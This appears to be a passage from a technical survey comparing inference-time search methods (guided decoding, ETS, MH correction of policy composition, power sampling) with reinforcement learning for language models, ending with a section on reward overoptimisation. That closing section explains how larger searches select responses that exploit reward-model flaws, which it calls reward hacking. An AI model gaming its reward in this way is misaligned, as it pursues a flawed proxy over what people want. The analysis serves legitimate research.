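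Each guided run also targeted a single objective, and scores on the others sometimes fell. Guiding the frozen model toward accuracy lowered engagement from 51.3 to 45.5 in maths and from 33.8 to 26.6 in tutoring. With the same guidance, the trained model's engagement fell only from 87.3 to 85.5 in maths, but it still dropped from 45.1 to 38.0 in tutoring. In these experiments, the trained heads set the balance between objectives, and the search then optimised for one of them. A single process reward model trained on all seven objectives improved every score over the frozen model, but it never beat the best specialised reward model.

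Guided decoding is slow if the model reprocesses the whole text at every step. Shen and colleagues keep the network's internal state for the chosen candidate and continue from it. With five candidates per step, this cut latency on maths problems from 165 seconds to 39. Choosing steps at random took 10 seconds with the same shortcut, so most of the 39 seconds is spent scoring candidates.

### Sequential Monte Carlo and ETS

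RMOD and MAHALO commit to the best-looking candidate at every step, whereas sequential Monte Carlo samples from a fixed distribution. It extends each of a population of partial responses by a few tokens, then weights each one, usually by its new estimated value divided by its old one. It then draws a new population in proportion to the weights. If four partial responses have weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the new population contains on average two copies of the first, one of the second, and half a copy of each of the others. When the responses are complete, a final round of weighting uses the actual rewards in place of the estimated values. With a large enough population, the output approaches the tilted distribution even if the estimates were rough. With a small population, the surviving responses often all share the same opening, which reduces their variety.

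*ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that needs no value model. At each of I stages, the base model writes M candidate continuations of the current text, then finishes each candidate K times. The average of exp(r/β) over these K completions estimates the factor in the formula for t(z | x, h). ETS picks one candidate with probability proportional to its estimate and continues from it in the next stage. With a single stage and a very small β, the method becomes best-of-n.

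With 8 candidates (M = 8), 3 completions of each (K = 3) and 4 equal stages (I = 4), ETS generates about as much text as 44 full responses, though most of it can be produced in parallel. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the distance to the tilted distribution. The bound shrinks as M and K grow, roughly in proportion to I/√M + I/√K when a smaller model writes the completions. It grows with I because each stage adds its own error. In their experiments, however, more stages gave higher accuracy, and they recommend 4 or 8 stages with K = 3.

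The ETS experiments use one objective. The reward is 1 if a completion's final answer matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise, so ETS needs neither a reward model nor the correct answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy averaged over two maths benchmarks, a science benchmark and a coding benchmark.

| Method | Average accuracy | Time relative to one response |
|---|---|---|
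| Base model | 60.6% | 1 |
| Best-of-n | 66.3% | 5.2 |
| ETS | 69.3% | 7.4 |
| ETS with a small model for completions | 66.5% | 5.3 |
| GRPO | 66.0% | 1 |

ETS beats the GRPO-trained model on all four benchmarks, though on the science questions it answers only one more of the 198 correctly. The comparison favours ETS because ETS pools many answers by voting, while the GRPO model answers once. Voting over several of the GRPO model's answers might close the gap. Li and colleagues also report the best accuracy they found within a time limit, which favours methods with more settings to tune.

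To save time, ETS can use a smaller model from the same family to write the completions, and correct for the difference with the ratio of the two models' probabilities. This brought both the time and the accuracy down to about the level of best-of-n, so the faster version has almost no advantage over it. Still, ETS is much faster than an MH method for sampling from the power distribution, which took 42 times as long as generating a single response.

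Agreement on a final answer is a poor guide to whether a response balances helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer with several objectives would have to replace the majority vote with reward models. ETS suits this because it scores complete responses and can therefore use a weighted sum or a threshold without training a value model for it. Li and colleagues did not test such rewards.

### Multiplying the probabilities of specialists

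Guidance can also come from other policies. In policy composition, a developer trains one specialist per objective and combines their probabilities at weights chosen later. If specialist i is the exact optimum for reward r_i, with the same base model and the same β for all, then π_i is proportional to p · exp(r_i/β). When the weights w_i add up to 1,

π₁(y | x)^w₁ × π₂(y | x)^w₂ × … ∝ p(y | x) · exp( (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)/β )

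The product of the specialists is the tilted distribution for the weighted reward.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) introduced MOD, a decoding method based on this idea. The formula applies to complete responses, but a language model writes one token at a time, so MOD combines the specialists' probabilities for the next token. According to the paper, applying a whole-response distribution token by token may hurt performance. Mixing MAHALO's heads does the same thing. In Son and colleagues' worst-case test on HH-RLHF, both MOD and averaging the specialists' weights did worse than guided generation with equal weights.

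Kurennoy and colleagues use an example with two policies and four possible responses to show where the bias comes from. Both policies start with token a with probability 3/8 and token b with probability 5/8. After a, both choose c or d with equal probability. After b, one policy chooses c 90% of the time and the other chooses d 90% of the time.

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Target at equal weights | Token by token |
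|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| a d | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| b c | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| b d | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |

The target takes the square root of the product of the two policies' probabilities for each response. This is 3/16 in every row, so all four responses are equally likely and half of the target's responses start with b. The token-by-token rule chooses b with probability 5/8, because both policies give it that probability as the first token. The rule doesn't account for how the policies differ after b, which makes every response starting with b unlikely under one of them. The same could happen when a helpfulness specialist and a safety specialist give similar probabilities to an opening but favor opposite continuations.

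### Correcting the bias with complete responses

The token-by-token decoder computes the information needed for a correction as it runs. At each step, it multiplies the specialists' weighted probabilities for every candidate token, then divides by the sum of these products over all candidates. That sum is 1 when the specialists agree and smaller when they disagree. Let ρ be the product of these sums over the whole response. The target distribution is proportional to the decoder's distribution multiplied by ρ. In the example, ρ is 1 for responses that start with a and 0.6 for those that start with b.

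Kurennoy and colleagues apply MH to this setting, with a fresh response from the token-by-token decoder as each proposal. The chain accepts it with probability

min( 1, ρ′/ρ )

where ρ′ belongs to the new response. The chain always accepts a move from b to a, and accepts a move from a to b 60% of the time. After one step, the probability of a response that starts with b is

5/8 × 5/8 + 3/8 × 5/8 × 0.6 = 17/32

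or 53.1%, compared with 62.5% before the correction and 50% under the target. Selection needs no reward model, because the decoder has already recorded ρ.

Importance resampling, the obvious alternative, draws the same pool of candidates and picks one with probability proportional to ρ, as soft best-of-n does with exp(r/β). With two candidates, it returns b 56.6% of the time. Kurennoy and colleagues' theorem comparing MH with soft best-of-n also applies here, so MH is never farther from the target than importance resampling when their pools are the same size.

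The proof compares both rules using the same candidates and random numbers. Whenever the rules choose different responses, MH's has the larger ρ. The decoder produces responses with a large ρ too rarely, and MH still returns too few of them after any finite number of candidates, so choosing them more often always moves the output closer to the target. Always picking the largest ρ would overshoot the target. In the example, it would lower the share of responses starting with b to 39.1% with two candidates and 24.4% with three.

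MH's advantage is greatest when the specialists are similar. Halving the differences between them reduces the KL divergence from the target by a factor of about 256 for MH with two candidates, but only about 16 for importance resampling and the token-by-token decoder. Kurennoy and colleagues measured the divergence on maths text by listing all continuations of up to four tokens, restricted to the most likely tokens. At equal weights and halfway through an answer, the token-by-token decoder's average divergence was only 0.0013 nats. With two candidates, MH removed 96.8% of it and importance resampling removed 76.0%.

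The bias builds up over a whole response. For the main experiments, Kurennoy and colleagues trained specialists for accuracy and brevity on a small Gemma 4 model and tested them on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. They found that the decoder's average divergence from the target was at least 0.7 to 1.6 nats, depending on the weights. With 17 candidates, MH raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points over the uncorrected decoder and shortened answers by 16 to 42 tokens. With three candidates, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.2 points and answers were 11 to 26 tokens shorter. In a separate test, generating three candidates in parallel increased latency by 16% to 20%, though it roughly tripled the number of generated tokens.

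Importance resampling did about as well, with accuracy within 0.14 points of MH's, so the theorem's advantage made no visible difference on this task. A majority vote over the same 17 candidates was 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate than MH, so it is the better choice for accuracy alone, but its answers were 12 to 36 tokens longer. MH better preserves the requested balance between accuracy and brevity if the pool contains suitable responses. When responses are long, it takes far more candidates to get such a pool.

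### Why a better sample can have a lower score

MH did less well on HH-RLHF. Kurennoy and colleagues combined specialists for helpfulness and harmlessness and scored the responses with the same reward models that had provided the preferences used to train the specialists. With 17 candidates, MH raised harmlessness by 0.04 to 0.09 points on the reward model's scale but lowered helpfulness by 0.08 to 0.11. The weighted score fell at helpfulness weights of 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.25, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

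This is consistent with the theorem because the target maximises the weighted reward minus a penalty for diverging from the base model. A sampler can get closer to the target by giving up some reward for a larger reduction in the penalty. In the two-policy example, suppose that 80% of the base model's responses start with a, that it then chooses c or d evenly, and that both policies are exact optima at β = 1. The tilted-distribution formula then implies that responses starting with b have a weighted reward 1.39 higher than those starting with a. Moving from the token-by-token decoder to the exact target lowers the share of b from 62.5% to 50%, which reduces the average weighted reward by 0.173 and the KL divergence from the base model by 0.205 nats. The full objective therefore rises by 0.032.

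Another reason is that DPO only approximates each specialist's optimum, so the product of real specialists can differ from the tilted distribution for the reward models' weighted score. The correction then brings the output closer to that product, which may not raise the weighted score. It selects by ρ, which measures how much the specialists disagree and contains no direct information about the rewards. A developer who mainly wants a high weighted score can instead apply best-of-n to the same 17 candidates, using the reward models.

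## Comparing search with reinforcement learning fairly

A search can score higher than a trained model for reasons other than better optimisation of the reward. It may have started from a stronger model, generated fifty times as much text, or taken a vote over several answers where the trained model gave only one. A fair comparison has to rule out these other explanations.

### A protocol for the comparison

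Search and reinforcement learning should start from the same model and use the same prompt format. Otherwise the result partly reflects earlier training. They should also optimise the same rewards, combined by the same rule if there are several objectives. Search with a good reward model can beat a policy trained on a bad one, even if reinforcement learning would do better than search with either reward model.

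The comparison also needs a reported budget, either of computation or of KL divergence. Matching computation shows which method makes better use of it, while matching KL divergence from the base model shows which method gives better answers without favouring one merely because it was set to optimise harder. The divergence is easy to bound for best-of-n and to estimate for a trained policy. It is much harder to bound or estimate for a finite MH chain, because the probability of ending on a given response is a sum over every path the chain could have taken.

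Comparisons should state the unit of computation, since methods can rank differently when measured in tokens, passes through the model or seconds. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) converts each method's work into equivalent passes through the model and also reports seconds per problem. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) compares a sampler in which several MH chains exchange responses with three good controls: a single chain with more steps, the same chains without exchanges, and best-of-n with the same number of generated tokens. The sampler beat all three, so its advantage did not come simply from generating more text.

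Both methods should choose their final answer in the same way. If the search votes over 64 responses, the trained model should vote over as many of its own as the budget allows. Otherwise, the benefit of voting can be mistaken for a benefit of search, as happened when ETS pooled many answers and the GRPO model it was compared with gave only one.

Each side also needs proper tuning. For the frozen model, this includes trying a low temperature before any search. For the trained model, it includes choosing the learning rate, the KL penalty and when to stop training. In one experiment in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026), the same training run scored 35.4% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, at its best checkpoint and 12.0% at its last. But picking the checkpoint by its score on the test problems would bias the comparison toward the trained model.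 *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using held-out training problems to pick the checkpoint.

Finally, something other than the optimised reward has to judge the answers, such as people, an answer key or an unrelated model, because a search that exploits its reward model's mistakes still gets high scores from that model. Repeated runs are also worth the extra compute on small benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same base model several times on 120 AIME problems, its accuracy ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

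### The power distribution

The most prominent head-to-head comparison uses a search with no reward at all. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, start from the suspicion that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more confident in responses that it already considers likely. If so, a search should be able to aim for the same effect directly. Their target is the power distribution:

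p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ_y′ p(y′ | x)^α

with α greater than 1. At α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature looks like the same operation, because it raises each next-token probability to the power α, where the temperature is 1/α. But it renormalises after every token, which gives a different distribution over whole responses. Suppose a model writes two-token responses with the probabilities below. (Karan and Du give a similar example, but its probabilities add up to only 0.9.)

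| Response | Base model | Power distribution, α = 2 | Low temperature, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| b a | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| b b | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The most likely response starts with a, but the base model chooses b as the first token 54% of the time and a 46% of the time. The power distribution raises a's share to 59%. Low temperature lowers it to 42%, because it adjusts the first-token probabilities without accounting for how b's probability is split between two continuations.

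Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, work out the size of the difference. Moving from low temperature to the power distribution multiplies the odds of token a over token b by

exp( (α − 1) × (H_b − H_a) )

where H is the Rényi entropy of order α, a measure of how spread out the possible continuations are after each token. In the example, a has only one continuation, so H_a is 0, while b has two equally likely ones, so H_b is log 2. The factor is therefore 2, which raises the odds from 0.73 to 1.45. A decoder that looks only at the next token cannot know these entropies, so it cannot reproduce the power distribution in general.

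Karan and Du use MH to approximate the distribution. Running a chain on full-length responses from the start could take a huge number of steps, so they build the response up in blocks:

1. Extend the response by a block of 192 tokens, drawn from the base model at a temperature of 1/4.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrite everything from there to the end of the current block.
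3. Accept the new text with the probability below, or else keep the old one.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, add the next block, and continue until the response is complete.

min( 1, [ p(new) / p(old) ]^α × q(old | new) / q(new | old) )

Here q is the probability that the low-temperature proposal generates the given ending. Since step 2 can go back to earlier blocks, the chain can change an opening that turned out badly. Unlike in QAlign, the base model's probabilities do not cancel, so the method needs token probabilities as well as text. It needs no reward model, training data or answer checker.

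### Power sampling against GRPO

Karan and Du compared single responses from the search with single responses from models trained with GRPO on the MATH training set. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of their three base models. HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests science.

| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
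| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Lowering the temperature accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points by which power sampling improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, and it takes no extra computation. The share of GRPO's MATH500 gain that power sampling recovers therefore depends on the baseline. It is 87% when gains are measured from ordinary sampling and 61% when they are measured from low-temperature sampling.

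On HumanEval, power sampling leads the Qwen GRPO model by 3.6 points, which is six of 164 problems and within the sampling error. Karan and Du accurately present this as a success outside the training domain, since the GRPO model was trained only on mathematics. The result therefore shows how well maths training transfers to code, and gives little evidence of what training on code would achieve.

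The Phi-3.5-mini results are much weaker evidence. GRPO barely improved the model on MATH500, the benchmark closest to its training data, and lowered the HumanEval score by 7.9 points. Power sampling's 59.8-point lead on HumanEval mostly reflects a failed training run and a base model that does far better at low temperature.

Both methods start from the same models and return one response, which is graded with answer keys or unit tests on these three benchmarks. The rewards differ, because GRPO learned from correct answers, which power sampling did not have. The inference budgets also differ. Karan and Du calculate that power sampling generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as a single response, while *Power-SMC* (2026) reports that the same method uses 16 to 28 times the inference resources of standard decoding.

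Tomihari and Sato reran the MATH500 test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four random seeds. Power sampling averaged 71.4% and low temperature 68.3%, so power sampling's lead shrank from 5.8 points to 3.1. They then took the four responses to each problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. With this selection, low temperature scored 75.6% and power sampling 74.2%, a difference of seven problems, which is too small to show that low temperature is better. But selecting from four low-temperature responses scored 4.2 points higher than a single power sample and, by Karan and Du's estimate, uses less than half the tokens.

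Other comparisons with best-of-n disagree. In *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026), best-of-n beat MH power sampling on MATH500 and did about as well as a sequential Monte Carlo version. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that best-of-n matches or exceeds power sampling, and attributes the gains to selection rather than to accurately approximating the power distribution. In *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), however, power sampling beat every other sampler tested, including best-of-n. The exchanging chains in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* also beat best-of-n at an equal number of tokens. Better samplers may therefore have a real advantage, but the original MH version has not reliably outperformed drawing several responses and keeping the most likely one.

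### When likelihood is a useful reward

The power distribution is also a tilted distribution. If the reward for a response is its own log-probability under the base model, the formula gives

p(y | x) × exp( log p(y | x) / β ) = p(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

before normalisation. This is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, as Tomihari and Sato point out. Karan and Du's α = 4 thus corresponds to KL-regularised reinforcement learning with β = 1/3 and the model's own likelihood as the reward. Power sampling can fail in the same way as any other search, by optimising a proxy that differs from what people want.

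How much the proxy helps depends on a covariance. If r* is the true reward, Tomihari and Sato prove that its average changes with α at the rate

d/dα E[ r*(x, y) ] = Cov( r*(x, y), log p(y | x) )

where both the average and the covariance are over responses from the power distribution at the current α. Sharpening improves quality as long as better responses also tend to be more likely. It is Lu and Jiang's formula for a gentle tilt, with log-probability as the combined score.

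In Dymetman's five-response example, each of the two wrong responses is more likely than any of the three right ones, and the covariance is negative (−0.089). The base model is right 50% of the time, while the power distribution is right 42% of the time at α = 2 and 31% at α = 4. Its accuracy approaches zero as α grows. Tilting toward a reward for correctness instead raises accuracy at every β.

Tomihari and Sato tested the condition by constructing artificial rewards on MATH500 that correlated with log-likelihood to different degrees. The change in reward from power sampling grew roughly in proportion to the covariance. They also ran the sampler on a model with random weights, where likelihood carries no information about correctness. The sampler produced more likely text, but accuracy stayed at zero.

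The covariance condition means that a developer with several objectives cannot choose the balance between them with power sampling, because its only setting is α. If helpfulness rises with likelihood and safety falls with it, a larger α makes the model more helpful and less safe, whatever balance the user wanted. A smaller α only moves the model back toward its original behaviour.

Adding rewards restores the dial. The target becomes

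p(y | x)^α × exp( (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)/β )

and the acceptance ratio gains the factor exp((s′ − s)/β), where s and s′ are the old and new weighted scores. The block-wise algorithm then has a practical difficulty, because most reward models score only finished responses. The reward can enter after the last block, or a value model can score the unfinished text.

Mittal and colleagues trained models toward the single-reward version of this target. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct and α = 4, the final checkpoint scored 23.0% on AIME 2024 without a task reward. Adding a reward for correct answers raised the score to only 24.1% with β = 0.01, but to 40.1% with β = 0.0001, where the reward was strong enough to overcome the preference for likely text.

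### Does training only sharpen the base model?

"Sharpening" can refer to two different claims. One is that training favours responses that are already likely under the base model, as the power distribution does. The other is that training makes rare but correct responses common without adding any that the base model could not produce. The tilted distribution for a correctness reward fits the second claim but not the first, since it can make an unlikely response more probable than a likely one.

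Mittal and colleagues tested the claim about likelihood by running the same reinforcement-learning procedure with different rewards. One version rewarded correct answers and another rewarded high likelihood under the base model, both without a KL penalty. They trained 3-billion-parameter models for 500 steps and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 1,000. The table shows single-response accuracy in percent.

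| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.3 | 29.5 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8 | 27.6 |
| Trained for likelihood, best checkpoint | 63.5 | 35.4 |
| Trained for likelihood, last checkpoint | 19.6 | 12.0 |
| Trained for correct answers, last checkpoint | 66.9 | 40.9 |

Power sampling almost matches training with a correctness reward on the easier benchmark but trails it by 13 points on AIME. Training for likelihood improves performance at first, but performance then collapses even as the likelihood reward keeps rising. This happens largely because short responses have higher likelihoods. Optimising likelihood better therefore does not lead to the model that a correctness reward produces.

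But the power-sampling figures are probably too low. At α = 1 the power distribution is the base model itself, so an exact sampler should score the same as ordinary sampling. Mittal and colleagues' sampler at α = 1 scored 47.7% on MATH500, against 58.3% for the base model, and 22.4% on AIME 2024, against 29.5%. Something in the implementation or settings lowered its scores by between 7 and 11 points. Compared with the sampler's own results at α = 1, sharpening helped on AIME too, by 5.2 points, but it still scored far below training for correct answers.

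Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their own GRPO models. On MATH500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from GRPO training for three pairs of base and trained models, much less than the 87% in Karan and Du's results. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, because Zhang and colleagues sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6. On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling or over always taking the most likely token.

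Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside its GRPO-trained version and let the base model write the response, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. The substitutions therefore recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

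Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its accuracy to 13.2% and recovered 35% of the gain, which is a good reason to match prompts and openings before crediting an algorithm. The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points. Inserting the base model's own most likely token at the same positions gave only 14.7%, so committing to a confident choice was not enough. Accuracy fell to 4.5% when Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule instead, forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain section breaks to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work.

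These results suggest that training changes a few decisions that redirect the whole response, and that the base model's likelihood does not identify the right ones. They do not show that training creates abilities from nothing, because the base model still writes 96% of the tokens.

### The dispute over pass@k

The claim that training adds no new responses is harder to test. Researchers usually rely on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. At k = 1, the trained model scores 60% and the base model scores 5%. At k = 256, the trained model still scores 60%, but the base model scores almost 100%.

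Yue and colleagues (2025) observed such a crossing, as Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*. Models trained with reinforcement learning led at small k, but base models matched or overtook them at large k. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mainly makes existing solutions easier to sample, and may narrow the range of problems a model can solve. *ProRL* (2025) reported that longer training let models solve problems that the base model could not solve even with many attempts. The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on the length and recipe of training.

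In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the base model caught up with the trained model when both were given many attempts, and may have begun to overtake it. Training raised pass@1 on AIME from 10.3% to 19.8% in their largest run, but at k = 256 the base model scored 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. The hybrid, which takes 4% of its tokens from the trained model, reached 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is larger than the sampling error, but its lead over the base model might not be. The trained model's token choices can therefore be useful even when its own samples are too uniform to benefit from many attempts.

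The evidence on whether power sampling keeps more variety than reinforcement learning is mixed. Karan and Du found that power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO on MATH500 for every k above 1, and matched the base model at large k. But when Zhang and colleagues allowed eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 80.0% of MATH500 and ordinary sampling solved 81.6%. Mittal and colleagues found that training for correct answers raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 45.6% to 66.7%, while power sampling reached 52.2%. Training therefore does not always reduce coverage at moderate k.

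Sun and colleagues asked how many attempts a base model needs to match a trained one. They compared public pairs of models under a common set of decoding and search methods. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 and identical decoding settings, the base model never matched the trained model's pass@k with up to four attempts. With 16 attempts, it did so under 13 of 24 settings. They then let the base model use a different search method and budget, and fitted a rule of the form

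N_base ≈ c × N_trained^e

where N is the number of attempts. The exponent e was 0.6 for MATH500, which means that 16 times as many attempts by the trained model correspond to only 5.3 times as many by the base model. For science questions and instruction following, e was 1.

The rule predicted the trained model's pass@k with an average error of 3.4 percentage points over four benchmarks. But a simpler baseline that Sun and colleagues call "base greedy" had an error of 3.7 points, and a paired test found no clear difference between the two. Also, with many search methods to choose from, some setting is likely to match any given curve. The study shows that a base model with enough attempts can match the trained model's results in this range, which is a weaker claim than that training works like a search.

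Pass@k calls for caution for two more reasons. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. More importantly, a high pass@k is useful only if something can recognise the right answer among the k attempts. A base model that ties at k = 256 is as good as the trained one only for a developer with a reliable checker and a budget for 256 responses. For other developers, the trained model's higher pass@1 matters more.

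The type of reward may also explain part of the disagreement. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quote. When only the complete quote was rewarded, Qwen2-7B, which already produced it about 3.5% of the time, learned it after 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B, which produced it about 0.5% of the time, never learned it. Clay and colleagues report that giving partial credit for getting closer can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. Partial credit can move the model step by step towards text that it would not have sampled at the start, which a sparse reward cannot reinforce until the model happens to sample it.

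There is therefore good evidence against pure likelihood sharpening, at least for hard mathematics. It is still unclear whether training does more than reweight what the base model can already produce. The answer probably differs between a short run with a right-or-wrong reward and a long run with more detailed feedback.

### Why the same reward model can favour search

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning depend on different properties of the reward, so giving both methods the same one is not necessarily neutral. Researchers usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them.

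Training also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. The gradient that updates the policy shrinks when the policy's likely responses all receive similar rewards, so training can be very slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the responses' rewards to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus raises this lower bound tenfold.

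They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, using a strong reward model as the true reward. They squeezed the true reward's scores together without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward with low variance. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly but had three to six times the variance. Training with the squeezed reward raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. The advantage did not last, because gains from an imperfect reward level off sooner and can reverse.

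The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for training one language model may be a poor choice for another. The guarantee for best-of-n does not extend to MH and soft best-of-n, because they use the gaps between scores. At a fixed β, a reward squeezed into a narrow range leaves them close to the base model. A developer can easily correct this by lowering β, which doesn't require a training run.

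Experiments with real reward models suggest the same. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct with best-of-n and with PPO, and found that a reward model's accuracy generally predicted the results of best-of-n better than those of PPO. *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise found that its accuracy scores are a useful guide for best-of-n, but that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good results in training. For training, it recommends reproducing the top-ranked reward model's recipe in one's own pipeline instead of downloading the model.

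Search can therefore outperform training with one reward model and underperform it with another that is equally accurate. A careful comparison repeats the test with several reward models and reports how much each reward model's scores vary across the base model's responses to the same prompt.

### Comparisons with several objectives

None of these tests of power sampling or of what training adds requires a model to balance objectives. Nearly all measure whether answers in mathematics, code or science are correct. Karan and Du also used AlpacaEval 2.0, which covers general requests but reduces quality to a single win rate against another model. That score doesn't show whether an answer became more helpful at the expense of safety. Power sampling beat GRPO on this benchmark by 0.5 to 1.0 points for all three base models, though GRPO training had again used only mathematics.

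The direct evidence on trade-offs comes from guided generation, but it departs from the protocol in other ways. RMOD optimized for the weaker of helpfulness and harmlessness, and its judge scored responses the same way, while the GRPO model had trained on an equal-weight sum of the two. Guided generation with equal weights is closer to GRPO's objective, and it led GRPO by 3.0 points, compared with 4.5 for RMOD, though it and GRPO were still at very different distances from the base model. MAHALO's trained models were better baselines, but no independent judge evaluated its results on general questions.

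A fair test with several objectives would fix the rule for combining them and the weightings in advance. The strongest baseline would be a separate policy trained for each weighting, with its own choice of β. The test would then compare search with reinforcement learning at each weighting, at matched divergence or computation, using an independent judge for each objective. A single averaged score could hide that search does better on helpfulness but worse on safety at every weighting.

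## When more search makes responses worse: errors in the reward

A larger search always finds responses with higher proxy rewards on average, but beyond some point the true reward can fall. This is overoptimisation, which many papers call reward hacking. It happens because a larger search is also more likely to find responses that the reward model overrates.

### A rare flaw and a large n

Suppose that 99.5% of a base model's responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model scores all of them correctly. The other 0.5% exploit a flaw in the reward model. Their true reward is 0, but their proxy reward is 1.2, higher than that of any other response. This reward model ranks 99% of pairs correctly, so it is excellent by the usual test.

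Best-of-n returns a flawed response whenever it draws one. Otherwise it returns the best of n honest responses, which has an average true reward of n/(n + 1). The average true reward is therefore

0.995ⁿ × n/(n + 1)

| n | Chance of returning a flawed response | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 14 | 7% | 0.95 | 0.87 |
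| 64 | 27% | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| 256 | 72% | 1.14 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.20 | 0.01 |

The true reward peaks at n = 14 and then collapses, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

### The 2022 scaling study and later work

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. Gao and colleagues used its preferences to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true reward followed

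best-of-n: d × (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gradually, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

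The curves differ partly because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first gained less true reward for a given rise in the proxy, but it reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

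Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, yet its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random noise alone does not explain the decline. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings an expected gain in true reward of

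Var(true) / ( Var(true) + Var(noise) )

With equal variances, the gain is half a point. This kind of noise makes search less efficient but never harmful. More search makes responses worse only if errors push bad responses to the very top of the ranking, as in the example, or if the noise has extreme outliers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which don't train a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fit these methods' win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

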